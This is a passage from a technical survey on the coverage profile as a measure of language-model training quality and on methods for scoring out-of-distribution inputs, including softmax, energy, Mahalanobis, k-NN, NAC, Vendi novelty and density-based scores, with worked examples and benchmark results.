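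For tasks where only the final answer matters, Chen and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of final answers instead of whole responses. This version of the profile can be larger than the original, although they state that it never is. Suppose every response in the data gives the same answer, half by one route and half by another, and the model gives one route a probability of 6% and the other zero. At N = 10, the original profile is 50%, because only the route with zero probability counts. The answer is 1/0.06 ≈ 17 times more likely under the data than under the model, so the answer-level profile is 100%.

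Together, the KL limit and the Best-of-N result suggest that limiting the shortfall to ε takes roughly exp(KL/ε) attempts. This estimate is far too high for long responses, because a response's KL divergence adds up over its tokens. At 0.01 nats per token, a 1,000-token response has a KL divergence of 10 nats, and limiting the shortfall to 10% would take e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, attempts.

### The main theorem

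The main theorem of Chen and colleagues explains why ordinary training can produce good coverage even when KL divergence is large. It makes three assumptions:

- The training examples are independent draws from the data distribution.
- The class of models that training chooses from contains the data distribution itself.
- Training finds the model in the class that gives the training responses the highest likelihood.

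For any N of at least 8, the chosen model's Cov_N is then, with high probability, at most a constant times the sum of a fine term and a coarse term. The fine term is the richness of the model class divided by n and by ln N. The coarse term is also a richness divided by n, but it counts two models as different only if they assign some response probabilities that differ by a factor of at least a fixed power of N. Neither term depends explicitly on the length of the responses. KL divergence has no such guarantee. Even for a class with a single adjustable parameter, Chen and colleagues construct cases in which the KL divergence is at least H/(4n) with probability at least ¼, where H is the number of tokens in a response.

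The proof relies on the logarithm's heavy penalty on low probabilities. Suppose a model gives 50 of 1,000 training responses less than a hundredth of their true probability. Its log-likelihood on those 50 is then more than 50 × ln 100 ≈ 230 nats below that of the data distribution. Since the data distribution is itself in the class, the model can be the best fit only if it makes up those 230 nats on the other 950 responses by fitting their accidental features. A class of limited richness doesn't allow this. If a model can gain at most 50 nats in that way, it can underweight at most 10 responses so severely. A larger N increases the loss in log-likelihood from each such response, which is why the bound includes a division by ln N.

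The second assumption matters because real model classes rarely contain the exact data distribution. Suppose every question has two equally common answers, and training must choose between two flawed models. The first always gives the two answers probabilities of 40% and 60%. The second is exact on 99.5% of questions, but gives one answer a probability of only 0.1% on a rare kind of question that makes up the other 0.5%. The KL divergence is 0.020 for the first model and 0.014 for the second, so with enough data training selects the second. But the second model's Cov₁₀ is 0.25%, while the first's is 0. Chen and colleagues prove that this can happen with a similar pair of models. The cause is the same as when a model does poorly on images of children because they are only 1% of its training images.

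The third assumption is also an idealisation. Developers usually train with stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the model after each batch of examples. For a simplified class of language models with fixed features, Chen and colleagues show that one pass through the data with this method can make coverage worsen as responses get longer. Dividing each adjustment by roughly its own size removes this dependence on length.

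### The graph-reasoning experiments

Chen and colleagues tested the theory on small Transformers that had to find paths through graphs. Each prompt lists a graph's edges, a starting node and a target. The nodes are arranged in layers, and some are dead ends. The first experiment uses eight layers of four nodes between the start and the target. Two randomly chosen layers each have two nodes that lead onward, one even-numbered and one odd-numbered, and the other six layers each have one, so there are four valid paths.

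The training data use only one of the four. For 90% of graphs, the correct path goes through even nodes in even layers and odd nodes in odd layers, and for the other 10% the reverse is true. Which rule applies depends on whether the sum of half the node numbers is odd or even, a pattern too hard for the model to learn during fine-tuning. The researchers first trained the model on both kinds of graph and a third kind with random valid paths, then fine-tuned it on the 90/10 mixture for 50,000 steps.

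KL divergence fell throughout the fine-tuning, but the coverage profile was best partway through and then worsened. The table shows why, using a simplified calculation for three invented checkpoints (saved versions of a model) that cannot identify which rule applies.

| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct path, common rule | 25% | 50% | 90% |
| Probability of the correct path, rare rule | 25% | 50% | 10% |
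| KL divergence | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Cov₃ | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| Pass@1 | 25% | 50% | 82% |
| Pass@12 | 96.8% | 99.98% | 97.2% |

The late checkpoint has the lowest KL divergence because it matches the 90/10 mixture. But on a tenth of the graphs it underweights the correct path tenfold, and 12 attempts often miss that path. The middle checkpoint does better with 12 attempts but much worse with one. A high KL divergence can therefore be harmful, and the better checkpoint depends on how many attempts the user can make.

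In their experiment for *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues found that the coverage profile and KL divergence predicted Pass@N about equally well for small N, but the profile predicted it better for large N. The plots in the 2026 conference version include only N = 4, 8 and 12. The researchers designed the task so that KL divergence and coverage would conflict, so the result doesn't show how often they conflict in ordinary pre-training.

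A second experiment varied the length of the paths, with 8, 16 or 24 layers between the start and the target. In 94% of graphs, only one path was valid. Another 5% had a choice of two nodes in half the layers, and the correct choice depended on every usable node in the graph, which the model could not learn from the 512,000 training examples. The remaining 1% had 16 valid paths, and the one in the data was picked at random. Across 16 training runs, the median final KL divergence grew in proportion to path length, while the median Cov₁₆ did not depend on path length.

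The hard graphs, 5% of the total, are enough to produce this pattern. On these graphs, a model that guesses evenly at each choice gives the correct path a probability of 1/16 with 8 layers, 1/256 with 16 and 1/4,096 with 24. The graphs' contribution to KL divergence rises from 0.14 to 0.28 to 0.42, but their contribution to Cov₁₆ stays at 5%, because Cov₁₆ doesn't change when a response already underweighted by a factor of 16 becomes even less likely.

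### Selecting checkpoints with a tournament

Choosing a checkpoint by its coverage profile is difficult because the profile depends on D(y|x), the true probability of a response in the data, which nobody knows. Developers can rank models by KL divergence without knowing D(y|x), because cross-entropy differs from KL divergence only by a constant, but the coverage profile has no such substitute.

Chen and colleagues instead compare the checkpoints with one another. They pair each candidate with every other checkpoint and calculate the share of held-out responses to which the other checkpoint gives at least N times as much probability as the candidate. The candidate's score is the highest of these shares, and they select the candidate with the lowest score. Among the three invented checkpoints, with N = 3, the early one scores 90%, because the late one gives the correct path 3.6 times as much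 probability on the common rule. The late one scores 10%, because the middle one gives the correct path five times as much probability on the rare rule. The middle one scores 0, so this method selects it, whereas choosing by lowest KL divergence would select the late one.

In the graph experiment, this tournament also selected checkpoints with a better Pass@N than the checkpoint with the lowest KL divergence. Its guarantee doesn't require the data distribution to be among the candidates, but the bound is loose. With N = 10,000, for example, the winner's profile at 1,000,000 is at most a constant times the sum of the best candidate's profile at 100, 1% and a sampling error. The tournament cannot detect a gap that all the candidates share, because no other candidate gives the missing responses more probability.

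### Limits and later work

Chen and colleagues state several limits of their theory. The coverage profile cannot be estimated in general, except mainly in distillation, where a model learns from a larger one whose probabilities are available. The data must also contain good responses to the task, and the theory gives no guarantee if they never contain a correct one. If a correct response has a 10% chance in the data and Cov at N/10 is 1%, the shortfall can be as large as 10%. The theory also assumes that prompts come from the same distribution before and after post-training. A shift towards prompts that were rare in the data would need a separate correction.

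*TailSFT* (2026) uses the coverage profile to study fine-tuning on example responses before reinforcement learning. The profile can't be measured, so the paper uses Pass@k with a large k instead. Pass@k requires a way to check answers and only describes performance on the tested problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) estimates Pass@k by sampling 256 responses to each problem and calculating the chance that a random subset of k contains a correct one. If one of the 256 responses is correct, the estimate of Pass@64 is 25%. The paper recommends reporting several values of k, because post-training can raise Pass@1 while lowering Pass@256.

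The amount of coverage needed is less clear for reinforcement learning than for Best-of-N. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could learn new behaviours, such as producing a particular quotation, from a sparse reward, which gives no credit for partial progress. Success depended strongly on how likely the behaviour was before training, and models that lacked coverage of it failed completely. This supports the idea that some initial coverage is necessary when rewards are sparse.

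Good initial coverage may not be enough. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) shows that coverage of the best responses can collapse during reinforcement learning even as the average reward rises, after which the model almost stops improving. A strong penalty for moving away from the original model prevents the collapse but keeps the model far from the best solution. In the paper's theory, periodically replacing the original model in this penalty with a more recent version avoids both problems. Best-of-N avoids the collapse because it doesn't change the model.

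Researchers have also begun to study coverage in robot-control models. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) tracks these models' coverage and reliability during pre-training and examines how both affect later training.

### Applying the same idea to inputs

The formula can be applied to inputs by replacing the data's responses with deployment inputs and the model's probabilities with the training distribution. The result is the share of deployment inputs whose density ratio q(x)/p(x) is at least N. This use of the formula is an illustration and does not come from Chen and colleagues.

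| Shift from training to deployment | KL(Q‖P) | N = 2 | N = 10 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children rise from 1% to 50% (case 1) | 1.61 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Children fall from 50% to 1% (case 2) | 0.64 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Children rise from 1% to 10% | 0.14 | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| A disease rises from 0.001% to 1% | 0.059 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Infants rise from 0% to 10% | Infinite | 10% | 10% | 10% |

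At N = 10, the value is 0.5 for the dangerous shift in case 1 and 0 for its harmless reverse. Unlike KL divergence, it also ranks the rise from 1% to 10% above the harmless case. This is because a category's deployment share q cannot exceed 1, so its density ratio can reach N only if its training share is at most 1/N. At N = 10, a category that made up more than a tenth of the training data never counts toward the value, however common it becomes in deployment.

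The measure also stays finite when the average density ratio is infinite. In the earlier example with training density 2x and uniform deployment inputs, the ratio is 10 or more only for inputs up to 0.05, so the value at N = 10 is 5%. If the two distributions are swapped, the ratio never exceeds 2 and the value is 0. An analyst can estimate the density ratio for inputs, unlike for responses, from category counts or with a classifier, as DetectShift does, provided there are enough examples of the rare kinds of input.

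The choice of N is somewhat arbitrary. A group that rises from 1% to 9.9% of patients doesn't count at N = 10, while one that rises to 10% does, so it is safer to report the measure at several values of N. Like the divergences, the measure doesn't account for the size of the training set. A group that makes up 0.1% of both training and deployment data has a density ratio of 1, so it never counts for N above 1, even if the training set has too few examples of it for the model to learn from.

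## Scoring single inputs from a classifier's outputs and features

A hospital that has compared its patients with a model's training data still needs a score for each individual input to decide whether to trust the model's answer for that patient. The most common OOD scores use the classifier itself, so developers can usually add them to a finished model without retraining it.

A neural-network classifier processes an input x in two steps. Most of the network turns x into an embedding h(x), the output of the second-to-last layer. The last layer turns the embedding into one number per class, called a logit. If zₖ is the logit of class k, the softmax function gives the model's probability for that class:

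pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

### Softmax and energy scores

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the highest probability the model assigns to any class. A low MSP marks an input as unusual. The score measures how strongly the model's output favours one label over the others, not how closely the input resembles the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trace MSP to a 2016 paper by Hendrycks and Gimpel and note that it is still competitive with far more elaborate scores.

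The energy score is −ln Σₖ exp(zₖ), and a high energy marks an input as unusual. Energy depends on how large the logits are, while MSP depends only on the differences between them. Logits of 10 and 7 give the same probabilities as logits of 3 and 0 (95% and 5%), but the energies are −10.05 and −3.05, so the second input is scored as more unusual. This scoring assumes that unfamiliar inputs activate the network less.

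### Distances between embeddings

The Mahalanobis score measures how far an embedding lies from the nearest class centre. One first calculates the mean embedding μ_c of each class c, and the covariance matrix Σ of the training embeddings around their class means. The score is

min over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c).

The matrix Σ⁻¹ makes a deviation count for less in directions where the training embeddings vary a lot.

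The k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) score is the distance from h(x) to the k-th closest training embedding, usually after scaling all embeddings to length 1. This distance is the radius needed to include k training examples, whereas the ball-mass measures count the examples within a fixed radius. The k-NN score is therefore the closest of these scores to a direct measure of coverage.

Output-based and distance-based scores can disagree completely. Suppose a classifier has two equally common classes and two-dimensional embeddings. Class A's embeddings are normally distributed around (2, 0) and class B's around (−2, 0), both with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. The best possible classifier then has logits 2h₁ for A and −2h₁ for B, where h₁ is the embedding's first coordinate.

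| Embedding | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), the centre of class A | 0.9997 | −4.00 | 0 |
| (0, 0), halfway between the classes | 0.50 | −0.69 | 4 |
| (2, 5), far from both classes | 0.9997 | −4.00 | 25 |

A minimum MSP of 0.84 and a maximum Mahalanobis score of 6 each accept at least 95% of inputs from the two classes. At these thresholds, MSP accepts (2, 5) and rejects (0, 0), while the Mahalanobis score does the opposite. About 14% of each class's inputs lie at least as far from their centre as (0, 0) does, so (0, 0) is ambiguous but not rare. Only about 4 in a million lie as far out as (2, 5). MSP and energy don't reflect this because the logits don't depend on the second coordinate, which doesn't help to separate A from B.

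### Neuron activation coverage

Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Activation Coverage*, borrow an idea from software testing. If training inputs rarely put a neuron into some state, the network may behave badly when a new input does so. Their score (NAC) takes four steps:

1. Multiply each neuron's output by the derivative, with respect to that output, of KL(u‖p), where p is the model's prediction and u gives every class the same probability. The product is large when the neuron contributes to a confident prediction. A sigmoid function then converts it to a state between 0 and 1.
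2. Build a histogram of each neuron's states over the training data, which gives a density κ(s) for each state s.
3. Set the coverage of a state to min(κ(s), r)/r. It is 1 for any state whose density is at least r, and 0 for a state that no training input produced.
4. Average the coverage over the neurons in each layer and add up the layers. A low total marks the input as unusual.

Liu and colleagues warn that if r is too low, a few stray activations are enough for full coverage, and if it is too high, a group of near-identical training examples can dominate the score.

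NAC also examines each neuron separately, so it can miss new combinations of neurons. Suppose every training input switches on exactly one of two neurons. An input that switches on both still has full coverage, because each neuron has been on before. Combinatorial coverage also misses new combinations when it checks only single features.

### The Vendi novelty score

Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measure how much an input would add to the diversity of the training data. For N embeddings of length 1, their measure of diversity is

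VS = N² / Σᵢⱼ (hᵢ · hⱼ)².

VS is 1 if all the embeddings are identical and N if they are all at right angles, so it works like a count of distinct items. The novelty of x for class c is the increase in ln VS when x joins that class. The full score multiplies this increase by the class's number of training examples N_c, weights it by a power of the model's probability for the class, and sums the results over the most likely classes. It can also subtract a similar term for the whole training set. Pasarkar and Dieng save time by approximating each class by the single direction in which its embeddings are most concentrated.

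Multiplying by N_c removes most of the effect of class size. Suppose all of a class's embeddings are identical and a new input's embedding is at right angles to them. Adding it raises ln VS by 0.181 if the class has 10 training examples and by 0.0020 if it has 1,000. Multiplying these increases by N_c gives scores of 1.81 and 2.00. The Vendi novelty score therefore measures how different an input is from a class's examples, but depends little on how many examples there are.

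An experiment on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, fits this. When Pasarkar and Dieng calculated the score from 1% of the training images, or about 13 per class, the average AUROC was 0.890. With all the images it was 0.886. (The classifiers themselves had still learned from the full training set.)

### Results on standard benchmarks

Both papers used OpenOOD, a shared set of tests, and report nearly identical results for k-NN, so their other figures should be comparable. The table shows averages for small networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of tiny photographs in 10 and 100 classes respectively. The OOD images were handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

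| Score | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | FPR@95, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | FPR@95, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.907 | 32% | 0.778 | 59% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.897 | 32% | 0.694 | 72% |
| k-NN | 0.930 | 24% | 0.824 | 54% |
| NAC | 0.946 | 18% | 0.870 | 40% |
| Vendi novelty | 0.941 | 23% | 0.827 | 52% |

NAC does best on all four averages, although it is three years older than the Vendi novelty score. Pasarkar and Dieng compared their method with 11 others, but not with NAC. NAC's results are uneven, however. For CIFAR-100 networks and images of scenes, its AUROC is only 0.731, against 0.794 for k-NN.

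On ImageNet, the Vendi novelty score wrongly accepted 39% of OOD images, averaged over three networks and five collections. The next-best method, a version of the Mahalanobis score, accepted 45%, and MSP accepted 60%. The Vendi novelty score was also more than 80 times faster than the next-best method on one of the networks. It does worst on new classes that resemble the training classes, and it accepted 76% of OOD images in the hardest of the five collections. Its three settings have to be tuned without real OOD data. Pasarkar and Dieng tuned them on images of random noise, which may not resemble the inputs a model receives in deployment.

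### What a classifier's features leave out

Li and colleagues argue that better formulas cannot solve the problem, because a classifier learns features that separate its training classes from one another, but not necessarily from anything else. They trained a network that classified airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The embeddings of dogs almost entirely overlapped those of cats, and the Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

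To find out how often this happens in larger models, Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet and trained a linear classifier, the "oracle", on their embeddings of ImageNet and OOD images, labelled as such. Real detectors don't have these labels. When tested on new embeddings from the same sources, the oracle still could not separate the two groups cleanly on the harder OOD collections. They call the remaining gap, 1 minus the oracle's AUROC, an irreducible error for any method that uses the features.

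A second problem is that useful information, where it exists, is hard to find, because only some of an embedding's hundreds of dimensions distinguish a given kind of OOD image. Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation, to ID and OOD embeddings together. They kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever number gave the best result. This raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by over 10 percentage points on average.

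However, the best directions depended on the OOD data. For one network, the 32 directions that helped detect one collection worsened detection of two others. A developer who doesn't know what kind of OOD input to expect can't choose the best directions.

These errors shrink only slowly as models get larger. The largest model tested, a vision Transformer called ViT-G/14 DINOv2 that was pre-trained on internet-scale data, still had an irreducible error of over 5% on ImageNet-OOD. This dataset, by Yang and colleagues, contains 31,807 photographs from 637 classes that are not among the training classes. The photographs come from the same larger collection as the training data, so the two are similar in style.

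Calling what the oracle measures "irreducible" is too strong, because the oracle draws a straight boundary through the embeddings of one layer, and a curved boundary might separate more of the images. A score such as NAC, which can use several layers, may also capture information that the last embedding has lost. The overlap between cats and dogs is still hard to attribute to these limits, because training that never requires a network to tell them apart does not reward it for keeping the difference in any layer.

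Output-based scores can also fail. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks on three OOD collections. With ImageNet images as the ID inputs, MSP had an average FPR@95 of 66.5%, and the energy score, the largest logit and the entropy of the prediction all had averages above 60%. On images of striped textures, all the output-based scores did about as well as guessing.

The opposite error is to flag a familiar image as out-of-distribution because it is ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mug, so low confidence in any one label is appropriate. The output-based scores distinguished these photographs from ImageNet-OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6, compared with the figure of about 0.8 that Yang and colleagues found for ordinary ImageNet photographs with MSP.

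Training several models and measuring how much they disagree is meant to separate the two kinds of doubt, since disagreement should reflect a lack of data. Li and colleagues approximated the set of models with a distribution over the last layer's weights. As they added training data for three known classes, the plausible models became more alike, even on inputs from new classes, and detection of those new classes got worse.

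### Outlier exposure

Another remedy is to show the model unfamiliar inputs during training. Outlier exposure adds a collection of outliers and minimises

(average loss on the training data) + λ × (average cross-entropy between u and the prediction on the outliers),

where u again gives every class the same probability and λ sets the importance of the second term. The model learns to be unsure about the outliers, so MSP falls for inputs like them.

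Li and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10, one with outlier exposure and one without. Outlier exposure improved the detection of most new classes, but not of handwritten digits, which look quite unlike the outliers. It also lowered accuracy by over 10 percentage points on familiar classes under covariate shift, such as blurred photographs or photographs from other collections. Training a model to have low confidence on many strange-looking images also makes it worse at classifying strange-looking images of familiar classes. For a hospital that buys a new X-ray machine, the lost accuracy could do more harm than the undetected inputs.

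A related approach gives the model an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It then recognised bottles and cans as OOD, but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups. The extra class helps mainly when its training examples resemble the OOD inputs the model will later encounter.

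### Rare classes

A rare class is a hard case because its inputs are valid but poorly covered. Suppose class B in the earlier example makes up only 1% of the training data. The best classifier then adds ln 99 ≈ 4.6 to the log-odds of A over B at every point, because A is 99 times as common. An MSP threshold that accepts 95% of all inputs rejects about 4% of A's inputs and 71% of B's. The model misclassifies about 20% of B's inputs, and the threshold rejects nearly all of these, but it also rejects another 52% of B's inputs, which the model classifies correctly.

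In this example, the share of rejected inputs distinguishes a dangerous shift from a harmless one. If B rises from 1% of inputs to 50%, the rejected share rises from 5% to about 38%. If B makes up half the training data and then falls to 1% of inputs, the rejected share stays at 5%. This only works because the classes overlap. If A and B were easy to tell apart, the model could classify B with high confidence despite its rarity in training, and MSP would not detect the rise in B.

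The other scores treat rare classes differently:

- **Energy** tends to be higher for a rare class if training has kept that class's logit low, but this depends on the network.
- **Mahalanobis** gives no weight to a class's frequency, but a class centre estimated from few examples is inaccurate. With normally distributed embeddings in 512 dimensions and a known covariance, a threshold that accepts 95% of a well-covered class rejects about 9% of a class with 50 training examples and 90% of one with five.
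- **k-NN** must reach into other classes if the rare class has fewer than k examples. Otherwise the effect depends on the dimension. With a hundredth of the data, neighbours are 10 times as far away in two dimensions but only 1.6 times in ten.
- **NAC** pools all classes in its histograms, so a rare class looks poorly covered only if it produces neuron states that common classes do not.
- **Vendi novelty** mostly removes the effect of class size by design.

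Experiments confirm that scarce classes make detection harder. In *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on a long-tailed version of it, in which the most common class, airplanes, has 5,000 training images and the rarest, trucks, has 50. The table shows results for MSP, outlier exposure with MSP or energy, and their own method.

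| Method | AUROC, balanced | AUROC, long-tailed | FPR@95, balanced | FPR@95, long-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.859 | 0.723 | 53% | 66% |
| Outlier exposure | 0.967 | 0.899 | 15% | 35% |
| Outlier exposure, energy | 0.966 | 0.893 | 15% | 41% |
| Wang and colleagues' method | not reported | 0.910 | not reported | 33% |

Each class makes up a tenth of CIFAR-10's test images, so this is also a rare-to-common shift, in which trucks rise from 0.4% of the training images to 10% of the test images. But the long-tailed training set is much smaller, with about 12,400 images instead of 50,000, so the imbalance may not explain the whole decline.

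A plot of the embeddings showed that the errors came from horses and ships, which were rare in training and overlapped heavily with OOD images. Airplanes and birds were separate from the OOD images. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model's predictions are unsure for both rare classes and OOD images because its training data contain too little of either.

Their method therefore pulls embeddings of the same rare class together during training and pushes them away from the outliers, but does not do this for common classes. It recovered only about one of the nearly seven AUROC points that outlier exposure had lost. Giving rare classes more weight in training did not help either, and outlier exposure's FPR@95 rose from 35% to 37%.

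Miao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition with Calibrated Outlier Class Learning*, point out that models often assign OOD images to common classes as well as rejecting images of rare ones. Lowering the threshold to accept more trucks would therefore also let in more OOD images. They add a separate outlier class and correct for the imbalance between classes.

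*Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (Feng and Ge, 2025) adjusts the sharpness of predictions separately for each class and chooses outliers by their similarity to common and rare classes. *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also relies on outlier exposure, using outliers that do not overlap with the OOD test images. This makes the test fairer, but such methods still depend on how well the chosen outliers represent future inputs.

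### Detecting new classes or detecting errors

Whether a detector should reject a misclassified truck depends on whether it is meant to find inputs whose class was absent from training (new-class detection) or inputs the model gets wrong (failure detection, the newer convention). Yang and colleagues associate failure detection with several papers from 2022 and 2023, including *Unified Out-of-Distribution Detection* by Averly and Chao. Averly and Chao describe their view as model-specific, meaning that the same image can be ID for one model and OOD for another.

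| Input to a model trained on adult X-rays | New-class detection | Failure detection |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, correct diagnosis | Accept | Accept |
| Adult, wrong diagnosis | Accept | Reject |
| Infant, correct diagnosis | Accept | Accept |
| Infant, wrong diagnosis | Accept | Reject |
| Patient with a disease absent from the labels | Reject | Reject |

Failure detection suits a hospital that wants to prevent wrong diagnoses, while new-class detection suits a developer looking for diseases to add to the training data. Both targets differ from coverage, because under either one the detector should accept an infant whom the model diagnoses correctly by luck, even if the training data include no infants.

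Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD to separate new classes from changes in style. They compared nine scores on 13 networks, and the table shows the AUROC of five of those scores, including the largest logit. OpenImage-O is an older collection of new classes from a different source.

| Score | New classes, OpenImage-O | New classes, ImageNet-OOD | Errors, ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.869 |
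| Largest logit | 0.879 | 0.805 | 0.841 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.799 | 0.831 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.760 | 0.648 | 0.659 |
| k-NN | 0.760 | 0.593 | 0.550 |

On OpenImage-O, the largest logit and the energy score beat MSP by about three points. Their advantage almost disappeared on ImageNet-OOD, whose photographs match the training data in style. MSP was the best of the nine scores at detecting errors.

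The largest logit had a small lead on new classes because it ranked misclassified ImageNet images as more normal than MSP did, not because it ranked new classes as more unusual. This helps in new-class detection, where those images count as ID, but failure detection should rank them as unusual.

Many scores also change sharply with an image's style. Yang and colleagues enlarged a photograph of an ostrich, and the network still classified it correctly with 98% confidence. On each of three newer scores, the original photograph ranked as more normal than over 99% of ImageNet-OOD images. The enlarged version ranked above only about 84% on the energy score and 61–62% on the other two.

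In a comparison of artistic images of familiar classes with photographs of new classes, MSP had an AUROC of 0.48, energy 0.39 and k-NN 0.37, so all three scored the artistic images as more unusual more often than not. Some scores even separated blurred photographs from clear ones in untrained networks with random weights.

How much Li and colleagues' results matter also depends on the choice of target. They count a score as failing when it rejects an ambiguous ImageNet photograph, because the photograph comes from the training distribution. If the goal is to catch errors, rejecting it may be right, since a model is more likely to be wrong when several labels seem plausible. Their experiment with dogs is stronger evidence against these scores, because confidently labeling a dog "cat" is a failure under either target.

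### Which scores work best where

No score is best in every setting, but the results follow a pattern. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared 22 scores on four collections of small photographs. They used a convolutional network trained from scratch with three different methods, and a fine-tuned vision Transformer. They used a separate model, CLIP, to measure how far each OOD collection was from the training classes, and grouped the collections into near, middle and far. To separate OOD detection from the detection of ordinary errors, they compared OOD images only with ID images that the model had classified correctly, and tested error detection on its own.

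| Task | Best scores, convolutional network | Best scores, vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on familiar classes | MSP and similar scores | MSP and similar scores |
| Near OOD | Energy, largest logit | No single type |
| Middle OOD | Distance to class centres or boundaries, energy | Reconstruction error |
| Far OOD | Distance to class centres, boundaries or neighbours | Size of the unexplained part of the embedding, among others |

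Reconstruction error measures how badly an embedding fits the main directions of variation in the training embeddings. The "unexplained part" is what remains of the embedding after removing its components along those directions.

These results support a more limited case for the detectors than their benchmark averages suggest. A developer can choose a score that suits the network and the expected shift, but rarely knows whether the shift will be near or far. Rankings also don't show whether the best score is good enough to use.

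Neural collapse seems to explain part of the pattern. In neural collapse, training draws the embeddings of each class towards a single point and lines up the class centres with the last layer's weights. Scores based on class centres did better when the collapse was stronger, as in the convolutional networks. Scaling the embeddings to length 1 before calculating the Mahalanobis score also helped. In an additional ImageNet test, the scaled version performed best more often than any other score, in 34% of cases against 6% for the plain version. This suggests that the lengths of the embeddings partly caused the plain score's poor results in Yang and colleagues' comparison.

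Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also trained a simple model to shortlist scores based on eight measurements of neural collapse, without any OOD data. They fitted it to one type of convolutional network and tested it on another. The gap between the best score on the shortlist and the best score overall was 55–80% smaller than the gap for any single fixed choice. This advantage did not extend to fine-tuned vision Transformers or to a set of 47 ImageNet models, where a random shortlist of the same length did about as well.

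## Scoring single inputs by estimated density

A generative model learns p(x), the distribution of the training inputs, whereas a classifier can discard any difference between inputs that doesn't help it separate its classes. The density p(x) seems to measure coverage directly, because a small region of volume V around x contains about n × p(x) × V of the n training examples. A low density should therefore mean that few training examples resemble x.

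Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trace the idea to Bishop. In 1994 he fitted a model to inputs from four classes, with 16 numbers describing each input, and detected a fifth class by its low likelihood (the density or probability that the model gives an input). The method can fail badly on images such as the CIFAR-10 photographs, which are tiny but still consist of 3,072 numbers each.

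### The house-number failure

In 2019, two research groups reported that generative models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle photographs, gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers from the SVHN dataset than to CIFAR-10 photographs. Morningstar and colleagues repeated the test with Glow, a normalizing flow. This kind of model converts an image into random noise through reversible steps, so its density for the image can be calculated exactly. Using low likelihood to detect house numbers gave an AUROC of 0.064, which means that when a house number was paired with a CIFAR-10 photograph, the house number had the higher likelihood about 94% of the time. When they trained Glow on house numbers instead, the same method detected CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUROC of 0.990.

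House numbers are smoother than photographs, which may explain both results. According to *Machine Learning* (2025), a review chapter, directions in which the training data vary little can dominate the likelihood. Differences between neighbouring pixels are a plausible example. Suppose a model correctly describes 1,000 such differences in photographs as independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 10 brightness levels, and that the standard deviation for house numbers is 5.

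Each difference then gives a house number an average advantage of (10² − 5²)/(2 × 10²) = 0.375 nats of log-likelihood, or 375 nats in total. The photographs' log-likelihoods have a standard deviation of about 22 nats, so almost every house number scores higher than almost every photograph. If the model is trained on house numbers instead, photographs score 1,500 nats lower on average and are easy to detect.

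### Untypical inputs with high density

The model in this calculation is exactly right, yet it gives its highest density to a perfectly smooth image that no one would expect to see. This is to be expected in high dimensions. In a 1,000-dimensional normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension, a sample's squared distance from the centre is a sum of 1,000 terms that average 1, so samples lie about √1,000 ≈ 31.6 from the centre, give or take 0.7. The density at the centre is about e⁵⁰⁰ times that of a typical sample, but the region around the centre has so little volume that samples almost never fall there.

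The typical set consists of the inputs whose negative log-likelihood is close to its average, the entropy. It contains nearly all the probability but not the densest point. The typical-set explanation is that images of house numbers fall in a region with high density but negligible total probability.

An atypical input can still be well covered by the training data. The centre is about 31.6 away from a typical training example, while two typical examples are √2,000 ≈ 44.7 apart. The centre would therefore count as better covered than real samples under a k-NN score or a ball-mass measure.

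Typicality also depends on which property one checks. Li and colleagues point out that the centre is untypical in its distance from the origin but typical in the average of its coordinates. A point whose coordinates all equal 1 is at the usual distance of 31.6, but their average is over 30 standard deviations from its usual value.

### Changes of coordinates

Density also depends on how one records the inputs. In the earlier example with training density 2x, an input of 0.9 has nine times the density of an input of 0.1. If one records x⁴ instead of x, the density becomes 1/(2x²), and the input of 0.1 now has 81 times the density of the input of 0.9, although the data are the same. The density ratio q(x)/p(x) stays the same, because a change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor.

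Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) reply in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that no change of coordinates can raise a density of zero, so inputs outside the support of P still rank lowest. This is true of the exact density, but a flow such as Glow gives every image a density above zero.

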